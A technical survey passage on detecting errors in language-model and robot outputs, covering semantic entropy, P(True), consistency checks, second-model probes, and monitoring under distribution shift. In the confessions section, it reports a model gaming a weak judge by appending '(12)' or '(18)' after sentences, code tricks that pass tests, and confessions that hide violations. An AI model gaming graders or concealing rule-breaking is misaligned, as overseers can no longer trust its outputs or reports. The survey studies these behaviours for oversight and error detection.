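If all ten answers differed in meaning, the entropy would be 2.30. A simpler score is the share of samples that agree with the main answer, which is 60% here if that answer belongs to the largest group. Unlike this share, the entropy also reflects how scattered the minority answers are. Groups of six and four would also give a share of 60%, with an entropy of 0.67. Six matching answers and four that all differ would give the same share but an entropy of 1.23.

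Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.687 for a linear probe on the final hidden state. But the ranking depends on the data. On HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that probes did far better than comparing ten sampled answers.

The grouping can be too strict. When a model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged an error. Long texts need extra steps because two sampled biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they cover. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the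 entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

The method in "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" is meant to detect only confabulations, which the paper defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. According to the paper, the method does not help with errors that the model makes every time.

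### What a single answer already reveals

Sampling ten answers is an expensive way to measure uncertainty if the probabilities behind one answer already show it. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this on short factual questions. They look at the first token that carries content, since in a short answer this token usually commits the model to a particular name or place. Their score uses the K = 100 most probable tokens at that position:

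first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of those tokens' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If one token has all the probability, the score is 1. If two tokens share it equally, the score is 1 − 0.69/4.61 = 0.85, and if ten do, it is 0.50.

First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820 across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of trivia questions, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples. It did better than agreement in all six combinations of model and data set, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave an AUROC of 0.700.

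Gabriel and Wang also found that a detector combining both scores had an AUROC only 0.021 higher, on average, than first-token confidence alone. The largest gain was 0.045. On questions like these, the ten extra answers mostly repeat information that the first answer's probabilities already contain.

The result probably does not extend to longer answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked for complete sentences, which often begin by repeating the question, so the first token determines little about the answer. This may be one reason token probabilities did much worse than semantic entropy in their tests.

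Temperature also matters when an engineer uses the probabilities to find errors. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve models that answer questions about images. On short answers, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1. At the low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to one token, which hides the model's uncertainty.

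### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The prompt contains the question and the model's proposed answer, and the model must label the answer (A) true or (B) false. The monitor uses the probability that the model gives to option A, instead of a confidence figure that the model writes.

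Models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters judged their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks, and larger models almost always did this better. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities they gave for an answer being correct were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding 20 judged examples helped, but it improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Models judged answers from smaller models better than their own, possibly because a model tends to produce answers that it also rates as plausible.

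Judgements of short answers improved when the prompt also listed five sampled answers, including the one to be judged. The list gives the model information about self-consistency by showing which answers recur. Farquhar and colleagues included a version of this method, with up to 20 judged examples, in their comparison. Its AUROC was 0.698, well below semantic entropy's 0.790, but it seemed to improve with model size.

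#### Agreement between answering and judging

A model can give a correct answer and then reject it. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT correctly added 7 and 8 to get 15, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The paper defines generator-validator consistency as the rate at which the two responses match.

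A model that always answers "True" would appear perfectly consistent. To avoid this, the researchers in some tasks asked at random for a right or a deliberately wrong answer, and counted the model as consistent only if its later judgement matched the request. In other tasks, the model had to choose between its own answer and an alternative, presented in random order. Chance is 50% in both designs. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, including 95% on trivia questions and 62% on an arithmetic puzzle.

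They then trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on its own consistent responses, without any labelled data. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, the quality of its answers improved by 16%, and the accuracy of its judgements improved by 6.3%. Because consistency rose much more than quality or accuracy, the trained model probably accepts some wrong answers that it used to reject. A team that uses the comparison to detect errors should measure its recall again after training for consistency.

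A model's probability of producing an answer can also differ from its judgement of that answer for harmless reasons. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but a model will produce the common term far more often. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, trained models so that the two scores would rise and fall together over all candidate answers. In later work, they explain that this is not quite the right target because of such differences.

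Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. If G is the probability of an answer when the prompt asks for a right one, and W is its probability when the prompt asks for a wrong one, the corrected score is

log G − log W

Suppose a model asked to name a noble gas says "helium" with 40% probability and "oganesson" with 0.4%. Asked for something that is not a noble gas, it says "helium" with 0.2% probability and "oganesson" with 0.002%. Each answer is 200 times as likely under the first question as under the second, so their corrected scores are equal, even though the model says "helium" 100 times as often. Under their assumptions, and if frequency affects right and wrong answers alike, a consistent model should judge each answer true with a probability of 200/201, or about 99.5%.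 A monitor that compared the judgement with the uncorrected probability would raise false alarms on rare but correct answers.

#### Training a model to report its failures

A team that can train the model can also train its self-reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

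In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this should favour honest reports. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time. Training on the main reward favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time, but an admission can point to the trick in the code. If the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, training favours honesty.

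One test of this argument used a judge that could not count words well. One prompt asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, and the judge accepted this. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate during training, and the model eventually reported nearly all the violations.

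OpenAI reports an average false-negative probability of 4.4% on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines a false negative as a response in which the model breaks an instruction and does not admit it in its confession. If the 4.4% is a share of all responses, the share of violations that go unreported is higher. For example, if 20% of responses contained violations, 22% of those violations would be unreported.

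Almost all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore better suited to detecting shortcuts and broken rules than factual errors, because a model that has learned a false date has no sign of an error to report.

The confession comes from the same weights as the answer and can use the activations that produced it, so it is a close equivalent of an auxiliary head. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training these shared weights for honesty could make the main output worse. It instead trains a small set of additional weights to produce the honest reports, and switches them off while the model writes its main answer. As with a head on a frozen backbone, training the reports then cannot change the main output.

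### Asking logically related questions

Nobody can check a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known, but a monitor can immediately check whether several forecasts are compatible. If a model gives an event a probability of 50% and its negation a probability of 60%, at least one forecast is wrong, because the two must sum to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules of this kind. Its procedure has a language model write questions related to an initial forecasting question, puts each question to the forecaster separately, and measures how far the answers violate the rule.

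One of their measures treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. The size of a violation is the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, this is

violation = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a violation score of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give a score of 0.057. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but the second pair scores higher because one forecast is close to 0.

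The checks were applied to forecasters based on eight language models, and each forecaster's average violation was compared with its Brier score. The questions came from prediction platforms and news articles and concerned events whose outcomes were already known. A high correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger violations also tended to make worse forecasts.

| Check | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
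|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A question and its paraphrase have the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check in the first row works well on both sets, while the negation check's correlation has the wrong sign on news questions. Part of the correlation exists because better models are both more accurate and more consistent. But the forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so the conditional check gives more information than this measure of general ability.

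Each data point in these correlations is a whole forecaster, so the correlations can help a team choose between forecasters. They do not show that a forecaster's inconsistent forecasts are less accurate than its consistent ones, just as an estimate of a batch's accuracy does not identify the errors in it.

Violations are also too common to be a simple sign of error. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of platform questions and 52% of news questions.

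Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve the forecasts by making them consistent. Their program replaces the original forecasts with the consistent probabilities that would earn the trader the largest guaranteed profit. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation become about 45% and 55%. They applied this to GPT-4o mini with three of the ten rules. The forecasts became more consistent on the enforced rules, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other rules reliably improved.

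This is possible because consistency puts few limits on a forecast. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. One that gives 90% to an event that will not happen and 10% to its negation is also consistent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to pass the checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better.

### Errors that the model repeats in every sample

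The main objection to all these procedures is that a model can make the same error every time. The agreement equations for three heads fail for this reason, and repeated samples from one model are even less independent than heads with different weights. Med-Gemma, the medical model that Ghassabi and colleagues tested, gave the same answers in five runs, although most were wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They call an error self-consistent if all 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 mean the same as the model's wrong main answer. They built one test set in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which none were, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

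| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Among methods that need no training, semantic entropy works best on the second group, but it does slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors. The sampled answers for these errors do not vary, so the errors get the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers do vary and get a higher alarm score.

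A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. Semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.75 if 30% of errors were self-consistent, but 0.63 if 60% were. The self-consistent share is likely to grow as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed the same or rose slightly.

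#### Using a second model

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is a second model. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They give the question and the first model's answer to the second model, train a probe on its hidden states, and combine the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

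They choose λ on separate labelled data. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845, and adding one on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead raised it to 0.879. The best λ was 0.85 with the large Llama model and 1 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the large models' probes replaced most or all of the information from Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states.

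A second model can also help without labelled data. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, solve mathematics problems and compared its token probabilities with those of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. At each token, the disagreement is the cross-entropy

−Σ p₁(y) log p₂(y)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the small and large models give to token y. To predict whether a solution would be wrong, they averaged the 100 highest values in it.

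| Problems | Small model's own entropy (AUROC) | Disagreement with the larger model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (varied mathematics) | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.817 | 0.851 |

The cross-entropy equals the small model's entropy plus the divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' probabilities are. If both models are split evenly between two tokens, the cross-entropy is 0.69, all of it from the small model's uncertainty. If the large model instead gives the tokens 90% and 10%, the cross-entropy rises to 1.20. The comparison is therefore between entropy alone and entropy plus divergence, so the gains of 0.055 and 0.034 are roughly what the second model adds.

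The larger model has 13 times as many parameters and solves these problems better on its own. A team with access to it could use its answers instead, unless checking a finished solution takes much less computation than writing a new one. The two models must also use the same set of tokens.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Answers can also vary without any error. If a prompt asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model might name the Royalists five times and the Parliamentarians five times. The semantic entropy is 0.69, although all ten answers are right.

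*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures the effect with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set contains a question with one right answer, a version with several, and a version too vague to answer without clarification. For the vague version, the test counts any answer as wrong unless it asks for clarification. The table shows how well three scores rank answers for rejection, averaged over five models. A value of 0 means the ranking is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it is perfect.

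| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 methods in the study did worse on questions with several right answers and on vague questions. When a question has several right answers, the uncertainty scores are too high, which causes false alarms. The scores are too low on vague questions, perhaps because a model keeps answering the same interpretation of the question.

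One response is to estimate how ambiguous a question is and adjust the predicted risk of error accordingly. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example of a question about the number of levels in *Pac-Man*. The answer can be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A detector based on semantic entropy estimated a 74% risk that the model's answer was wrong. Adding an ambiguity predictor lowered the estimate to almost 0.

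For one model, Qwen3-14B, the ambiguity predictor raised the rejection score of semantic entropy on trivia questions from 0.641 to 0.759, but the true ambiguity labels raised it only to 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the predictor's graded probabilities are more useful than yes-or-no labels. The predictor may also do better because it uses other information about the samples, which may indicate errors as well as ambiguity. The 0.032 gain with true labels is therefore a safer estimate of what knowing about ambiguity adds. Ambiguity is also hard to predict, with AUROCs of about 0.62 on these questions and 0.73 on a data set built to contain ambiguous ones.

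A monitor can instead clarify the question and sample again. If "Who won the championship in 2024?" gives five different names, but each version that specifies a sport and a competition gives only one, the variation came from the question's ambiguity. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarification greatly reduced the variation for questions identified as ambiguous, but had little effect where the model lacked the knowledge. Sampling answers to every version takes a lot of computation, so *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) samples interpretations of the question without answering them. This used far fewer tokens and detected ambiguity better than comparing answers, but the average AUROC was only 0.63.

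### What each procedure costs

The table shows the extra work for one short answer that the model has already written.

| Procedure | Extra model calls | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | 1, with a one-token reply | Token probabilities |
| P(True) with five listed samples | 5 | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 10 | A model to compare meanings |
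| Confession | 1, with a long reply | Special training |
| Negation check | 1 | A reworded question |
| Conditional check | 2 | Two reworded questions |
| Token disagreement with a second model | 1 pass of the second model over the text | Both models' token probabilities |
| Probe on a second model | 1 pass of the second model over the text | Hidden states and labelled answers |

Comparing the meanings of answers can take more model calls than sampling the answers. Each new answer is compared in both directions with one member of every existing group, so ten answers that all differ can require 45 comparisons, or 90 judgements. A small specialised network can make these judgements. For related questions, Paleka and colleagues also used a language model to write each new question and to check that it had the intended logical relation to the original.

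Seifi and colleagues compared the compute use and performance of several procedures on their image questions. Compute use of 2× means twice the compute needed for the answer alone.

| Procedure | Cost | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, one-sentence answers | AUROC, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy at temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
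| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Sampling gives little information on multiple-choice questions, where ten sampled answers formed only about two groups on average. On long answers, the best sampling method, a refinement of semantic entropy, scored 0.74. But for models with 26 to 72 billion parameters, P(True) did better on long answers (0.76 compared with 0.72).

A simple rule that used token entropy for short answers and P(True) for longer ones had an average AUROC of 0.74, matching the best sampling method with less than a fifth of the computation. When up to 20% of the kept answers were allowed to be wrong, the models could answer 48% of the questions with this rule, compared with up to 76% with a perfect ranking.

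## Where the link between errors breaks under distribution shift

Engineers fit a monitor on old data, and that data determines what its scores mean. In the worked example at the start, an alarm meant a 40% risk of error and silence meant 4.7%. These figures remain correct on new data only if

P_new(main output wrong | s) = P_old(main output wrong | s)

for every score s. The monitor computes s from the input, so each side is an average over all the inputs that receive that score. A shift can break the equation by changing the right answers to the same inputs. It can also change which inputs receive a given score, for instance by adding many on which the main output fails and the auxiliary head does not.

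### Five ways the link can fail

| What the shift does | Alarm rate | Main output's error rate | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms only the main output | Unchanged | Rises | Labelled samples contain errors with ordinary scores |
| Harms only the auxiliary output | Rises | Unchanged | Most alarms turn out to be false |
| Changes what the labels mean | Unchanged | Usually rises | Only new labels show it |
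| Takes the indicator head out of its range | Rises or falls arbitrarily | Any | Scores pile up at one value or leave their usual range |
| Makes both outputs fail and agree | Unchanged or falls | Rises | Another sensor, another model or new labels contradict both |

Suppose a shift makes the main output in the worked example wrong on a third of the inputs it used to get right, while the auxiliary head works as before. The main output's errors rise from 1,000 to 4,000 per 10,000 inputs, but the alarm rate stays at 15%. Recall falls from 60% to 22.5%, and the error rate among outputs without an alarm rises from 4.7% to 36%. A reviewer could notice this from a small labelled sample, since 100 outputs without an alarm would contain about 36 errors instead of five.

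An auxiliary task can also become so easy that the head's error no longer indicates error in the main output. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from video frames of aeroplanes. Most of the frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the angle of rotation, so a head that predicts rotation can be right without using any feature that the classifier needs.

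The opposite failure occurs when a batch contains many objects with no natural upright position. The rotation head makes more errors on these objects, but the classifier does not. If the auxiliary head in the worked example starts to fail on 40% of the inputs it used to get right, the alarm rate rises from 15% to 49%. Precision falls from 40% to about 16%, although the main output is as accurate as before.

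The right answer can also change while the input stays the same. A hospital model might predict from a patient's record whether the patient will soon need a ventilator. If doctors start to ventilate patients later than they used to, the same record leads to a different outcome. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Lu and Nemati, 2025) lists such changes in clinical practice as a limitation of its method. No indicator computed from the record can detect the change, because the record and the features the model derives from it are the same as before.

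*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learned relation between inputs and labels can break almost completely. The paper's models use the measured abundance of RNA molecules to predict how strongly those molecules respond in a gene-silencing experiment. A linear model's predictions had a rank correlation with the labels of 0.442 on cells like those it was trained on and 0.399 on a different cell line. When the model was trained on day 2 measurements and tested on day 7 measurements, the correlation was 0.008, and more flexible models reached at most 0.139.

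In one study, the correlations between individual features and the labels stayed fairly stable across cell lines but changed sharply over time. A team with some new labels can check whether the correlations in its own data have changed. The study is only an analogy for monitors, since it had no auxiliary head and the inputs changed as well.

A head can output almost anything when its features leave the range it was fitted on. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, report an extreme case with AoE, a network that infers a robot's movement from two camera images. In simulated tasks with noisy images, replaying the recorded movements completed the task in 83.8% of runs, but replaying the movements AoE inferred from the recorded images succeeded in 0.0%. AoE's movements succeeded in between 54% and 61% of runs with changes to the background,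 lighting, layout, camera or wording of the instruction.

A monitor that compared a robot's movements with AoE's estimates would have flagged good movements in the noisy scenes. AoE is a separate frozen network, not a head on a shared backbone, but a head can fail in the same way.

Finally, both outputs can be wrong and still agree, as in the white lorry example or when a language model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

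### When a small auxiliary error limits the main error

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, a small auxiliary loss guarantees a small error in the main output. Their theorem applies to world action models whose image and action predictions depend on shared features h. The auxiliary loss L measures how far AoE's output for the predicted image is from its output for the recorded image and from the target computed from the true movement.

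Let h* be features that reproduce the recorded image exactly. For features close to h*, the error in the predicted action a satisfies

‖a − a*‖ ≤ κ(√(L/2) + ε_aux/2) + C‖h − h*‖² + ε_head

where a* is the right action, ε_aux is AoE's error on the recorded image, and ε_head is the error that the action head would make even with the features h*. The term with C allows for curvature and grows quickly as the features move away from h*, so the bound says little about large shifts.

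The number κ compares how strongly the action and the auxiliary signal respond to changes in the features. The bound requires a finite κ such that, for every small change Δh under consideration,

‖BΔh‖ ≤ κ‖JΔh‖

where BΔh is the resulting change in the action and JΔh the resulting change in the auxiliary signal. Every feature change that moves the action must therefore also move the auxiliary signal.

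Suppose the action is 2h₁ + 3h₂ and the auxiliary signal is h₁. An error of 0.1 in h₁ changes the action by 0.2 and the signal by 0.1, but the same error in h₂ changes the action by 0.3 and leaves the signal unchanged, so no finite κ satisfies the condition. A shift that affects only h₂ can therefore harm the main output without affecting the auxiliary one. Zhao and colleagues add a separate term to the bound for such changes, and reducing the auxiliary loss does not limit this term.

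Because the bound is an upper limit, a small L can justify trusting the main output, but a large L does not necessarily mean the action is bad. The bound also applies to training, not monitoring, because computing L requires the recorded future image and the true movement.

### Gradient alignment in test-time training

Test-time training uses the auxiliary loss to correct the model's features rather than to flag likely errors. The version Sun and colleagues tested has three steps.

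1. Train a classifier and a rotation head together on shared early layers.
2. For each new image, make randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotate them, and take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss. These steps change the shared layers.
3. Classify the image with the changed layers, then restore the original weights.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes for the next image.

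A linear model shows when this helps. Let the features be Ax, the main prediction v · Ax and the auxiliary prediction w · Ax. Call the two errors e_m and e_s, each defined as the right answer minus the prediction, and let each loss be half the squared error. One gradient step of size η on the auxiliary loss changes A, which changes the main prediction by

η × e_s × (v · w) × ‖x‖²

The inner product of the two losses' gradients with respect to A is

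e_m × e_s × (v · w) × ‖x‖²

If this is positive, the step moves the main prediction towards the right answer. It is positive when the two errors have the same sign and v and w point in broadly the same direction, or when the errors have opposite signs and v and w point in broadly opposite directions.

Suppose e_m = 2, e_s = 1, v · w = 0.5, ‖x‖ = 1 and η = 0.1. The step reduces the main error from 2 to 1.95 and the main loss from 2.00 to 1.90. If e_s is −1 instead, the step raises the main error to 2.05 and the main loss to 2.10.

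The result extends to other smooth losses. Let g_m and g_s be the gradients of the main loss L_m and the auxiliary loss, and let β limit how fast g_m can change as the weights θ move. Then

L_m(θ − ηg_s) ≤ L_m(θ) − η(g_m · g_s) + ½βη²‖g_s‖²

For a small enough step, the second term outweighs the third. If the inner product of the gradients exceeds ε and neither gradient's norm exceeds G, a step of size ε/(βG²) lowers the main loss by at least ε²/(2βG²).

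Sun and colleagues state their theorem for convex losses, which deep networks do not have, so they also tested the idea on image classifiers. They used 75 test sets covering 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The average inner product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in test error, or 0.89 for the online version. Each data point is an average over a whole test set, not a single image.

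On the aeroplane frames with black margins, test-time training left accuracy unchanged at 70.2%. On ships, where the rotation task is more meaningful, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 77.8%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10, it lowered error only from 16.7% to 15.9%.

A monitor uses the size of the auxiliary error, while test-time training also depends on its direction, so errors can be linked without the gradients being aligned, and vice versa. Suppose fog makes both errors large but leaves their signs unrelated. A high auxiliary loss then correctly indicates a large main error, but the inner product of the gradients averages zero, so adaptation does not help on average. Conversely, an auxiliary error of 0.01 in the right direction gives a positive inner product but is too small to indicate a main error of 2. Measuring alignment also requires labels, because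 g_m depends on the correct answer.

### When adapting to the auxiliary task hurts

Too much adaptation can fit the features to the auxiliary task at the main task's expense. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues) demonstrated this with points that form two interlocking crescents. The main task was to identify which crescent a point belongs to, and the auxiliary task was to identify which side of a line it lies on. A small network learned both with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then moved and rotated the points in 150 set-ups.

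Test-time training worked well after mild shifts, but its benefit disappeared quickly as the shifts grew. In one case, a shift reduced accuracy to 50%, and adaptation moved the decision boundary even further from the correct position. A modified method reached 93% accuracy by storing the mean and covariance of the training features and penalising adaptation that leaves the new features far from them.

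Liu and colleagues also calculate what happens if adaptation continues until the features contain no information about the main label y_m beyond what the auxiliary label y_s provides. The main output's accuracy is then

Σ P(y_s) × Σ P(y_m | y_s)²

where the first sum runs over auxiliary labels and the second over main labels. With two main classes, if each auxiliary label makes one of them 90% likely, the accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If it makes one of them only 70% likely, the accuracy is 58%. An image's rotation angle reveals nothing about which of ten equally common classes it belongs to, so with rotation the formula gives 10%, which is chance.

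The formula assumes that the network solved both tasks perfectly in training, that label frequencies do not change, and that the new features are distributed like the old ones. In practice, adaptation usually stops long before the features lose all other information. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Liu and colleagues found an error rate of 14.3% with rotation-based test-time training and 29.1% without adaptation.

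Lu and Nemati got mixed results with a network that predicts from hospital records whether an intensive care patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. Its auxiliary tasks are reconstructing the patient's measurements and filling in hidden ones. They trained it on patients from one hospital, Site A, and tested it on later patients there, on patients from Site B, and on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records. Their method, AdaTTT, more often hides the measurements that matter most to the main prediction. It also draws the features towards four reference points from the training data. The table gives AUROCs for predicting ventilation, not for detecting errors.

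| Test set | No adaptation | Ordinary test-time training | AdaTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, later patients | 0.840 | 0.826 | 0.850 |
| Site B | 0.838 | 0.828 | 0.841 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.753 | 0.765 | 0.772 |

Ordinary test-time training made predictions worse at both hospitals but better on MIMIC-IV, where the unadapted network was weakest. With the crescents, by contrast, large shifts caused problems. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to whether adaptation will help.

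The differences are small given that the test sets have only 104, 141 and 244 positive cases. The published error margins account for variation between repeated runs of the method but not for the choice of patients. Lu and Nemati also tried carrying the changes over from one patient to the next. At Site B and on MIMIC-IV, this helped at first, but performance declined as the changes accumulated.

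Adapting the model by minimizing the auxiliary loss also makes that loss a weaker error indicator. The gradient steps reduce it directly, so a low value afterwards is no longer good evidence that the main output is right. A team that wants to use the loss for both adaptation and error detection should record its value before adapting.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Without assumptions about the shift, unlabelled data from the new setting cannot show whether the link still holds. Suppose a detector distinguishes images only by whether they contain an upright shape, and reports a pedestrian whenever they do. In 1,000 training images, all 500 pedestrians have the shape, and so do 125 of the 500 scenes without a pedestrian, so the detector makes 125 errors. In a new batch of 1,000 images, 400 have the shape, down from 625 in training. There are at least two possible explanations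 for the drop.

| | Pedestrians in the new batch | Detector's errors |
|---|---|---|
| An image with the shape still contains a pedestrian 80% of the time | 320 | 80 (8%) |
| Pedestrians are rarer, but a quarter of the scenes without one still have the shape | 200 | 200 (20%) |

The images are the same in both cases, so the features, confidences and auxiliary head outputs are too. Any method that correctly estimates 8% in the first case must be wrong in the second.

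*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result: even if we know the full distribution of old inputs and labels and the full distribution of new inputs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between new inputs and labels. The table's first row assumes that the probability of each label given the image stays fixed. The second assumes that the distribution of images within each label stays fixed and only the label frequencies change. Either assumption would be enough to determine the accuracy, but the images do not show which one is true.

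Error-estimation methods can still work on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold on labelled old data so that the share of outputs below it equals the error rate. The share of new outputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on the new data. This rule sets the threshold that Deng and colleagues had no way to choose without labels in their rotation study.

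On many corrupted or newly collected data sets, the estimates were off by less than six points on average. They were off by about 7 to 18 points when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties of the known classes, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data.

A fitted line can fail in the same way. Garg and colleagues took a method that estimates accuracy from the average fall in confidence and corrected it with a line fitted on shifts that involved only familiar varieties. On unfamiliar varieties, the line reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but the simple threshold method had an error of 10.2 points without one. Deng and colleagues fitted their line for rotation accuracy only on distorted images, so it has the same weakness.

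### A robot probe on a new kind of shift

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether a probe fitted on one visual disturbance works on another. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter robot controller that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. Mahato and Ren ran it on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes for each condition, and recorded activations from one of its middle layers at every step.

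Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. The researchers fitted a linear probe on these runs to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to runs with camera jitter, which moved the image, and to runs with a colour shift, which changed the strength of the red, green and blue channels.

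| Disturbance | AUROC of the fitted probe | AUROC of a simpler score |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle (used for fitting) | 0.972 | 0.654 |
| Camera jitter | 0.689 | 0.635 |
| Colour shift | Undefined | Undefined |

The simpler score measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average successful episode to the average failed one. It was much weaker than the probe but lost little under camera jitter, whereas the probe's average precision fell from 0.352 to 0.062, close to the simpler score's 0.051. Most of the advantage the probe gained from fitting was therefore specific to the black rectangle.

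The colour shift caused no failures in 100 episodes. This shows that the controller tolerates the shift, but it provides no evidence about whether the probe can detect failures.

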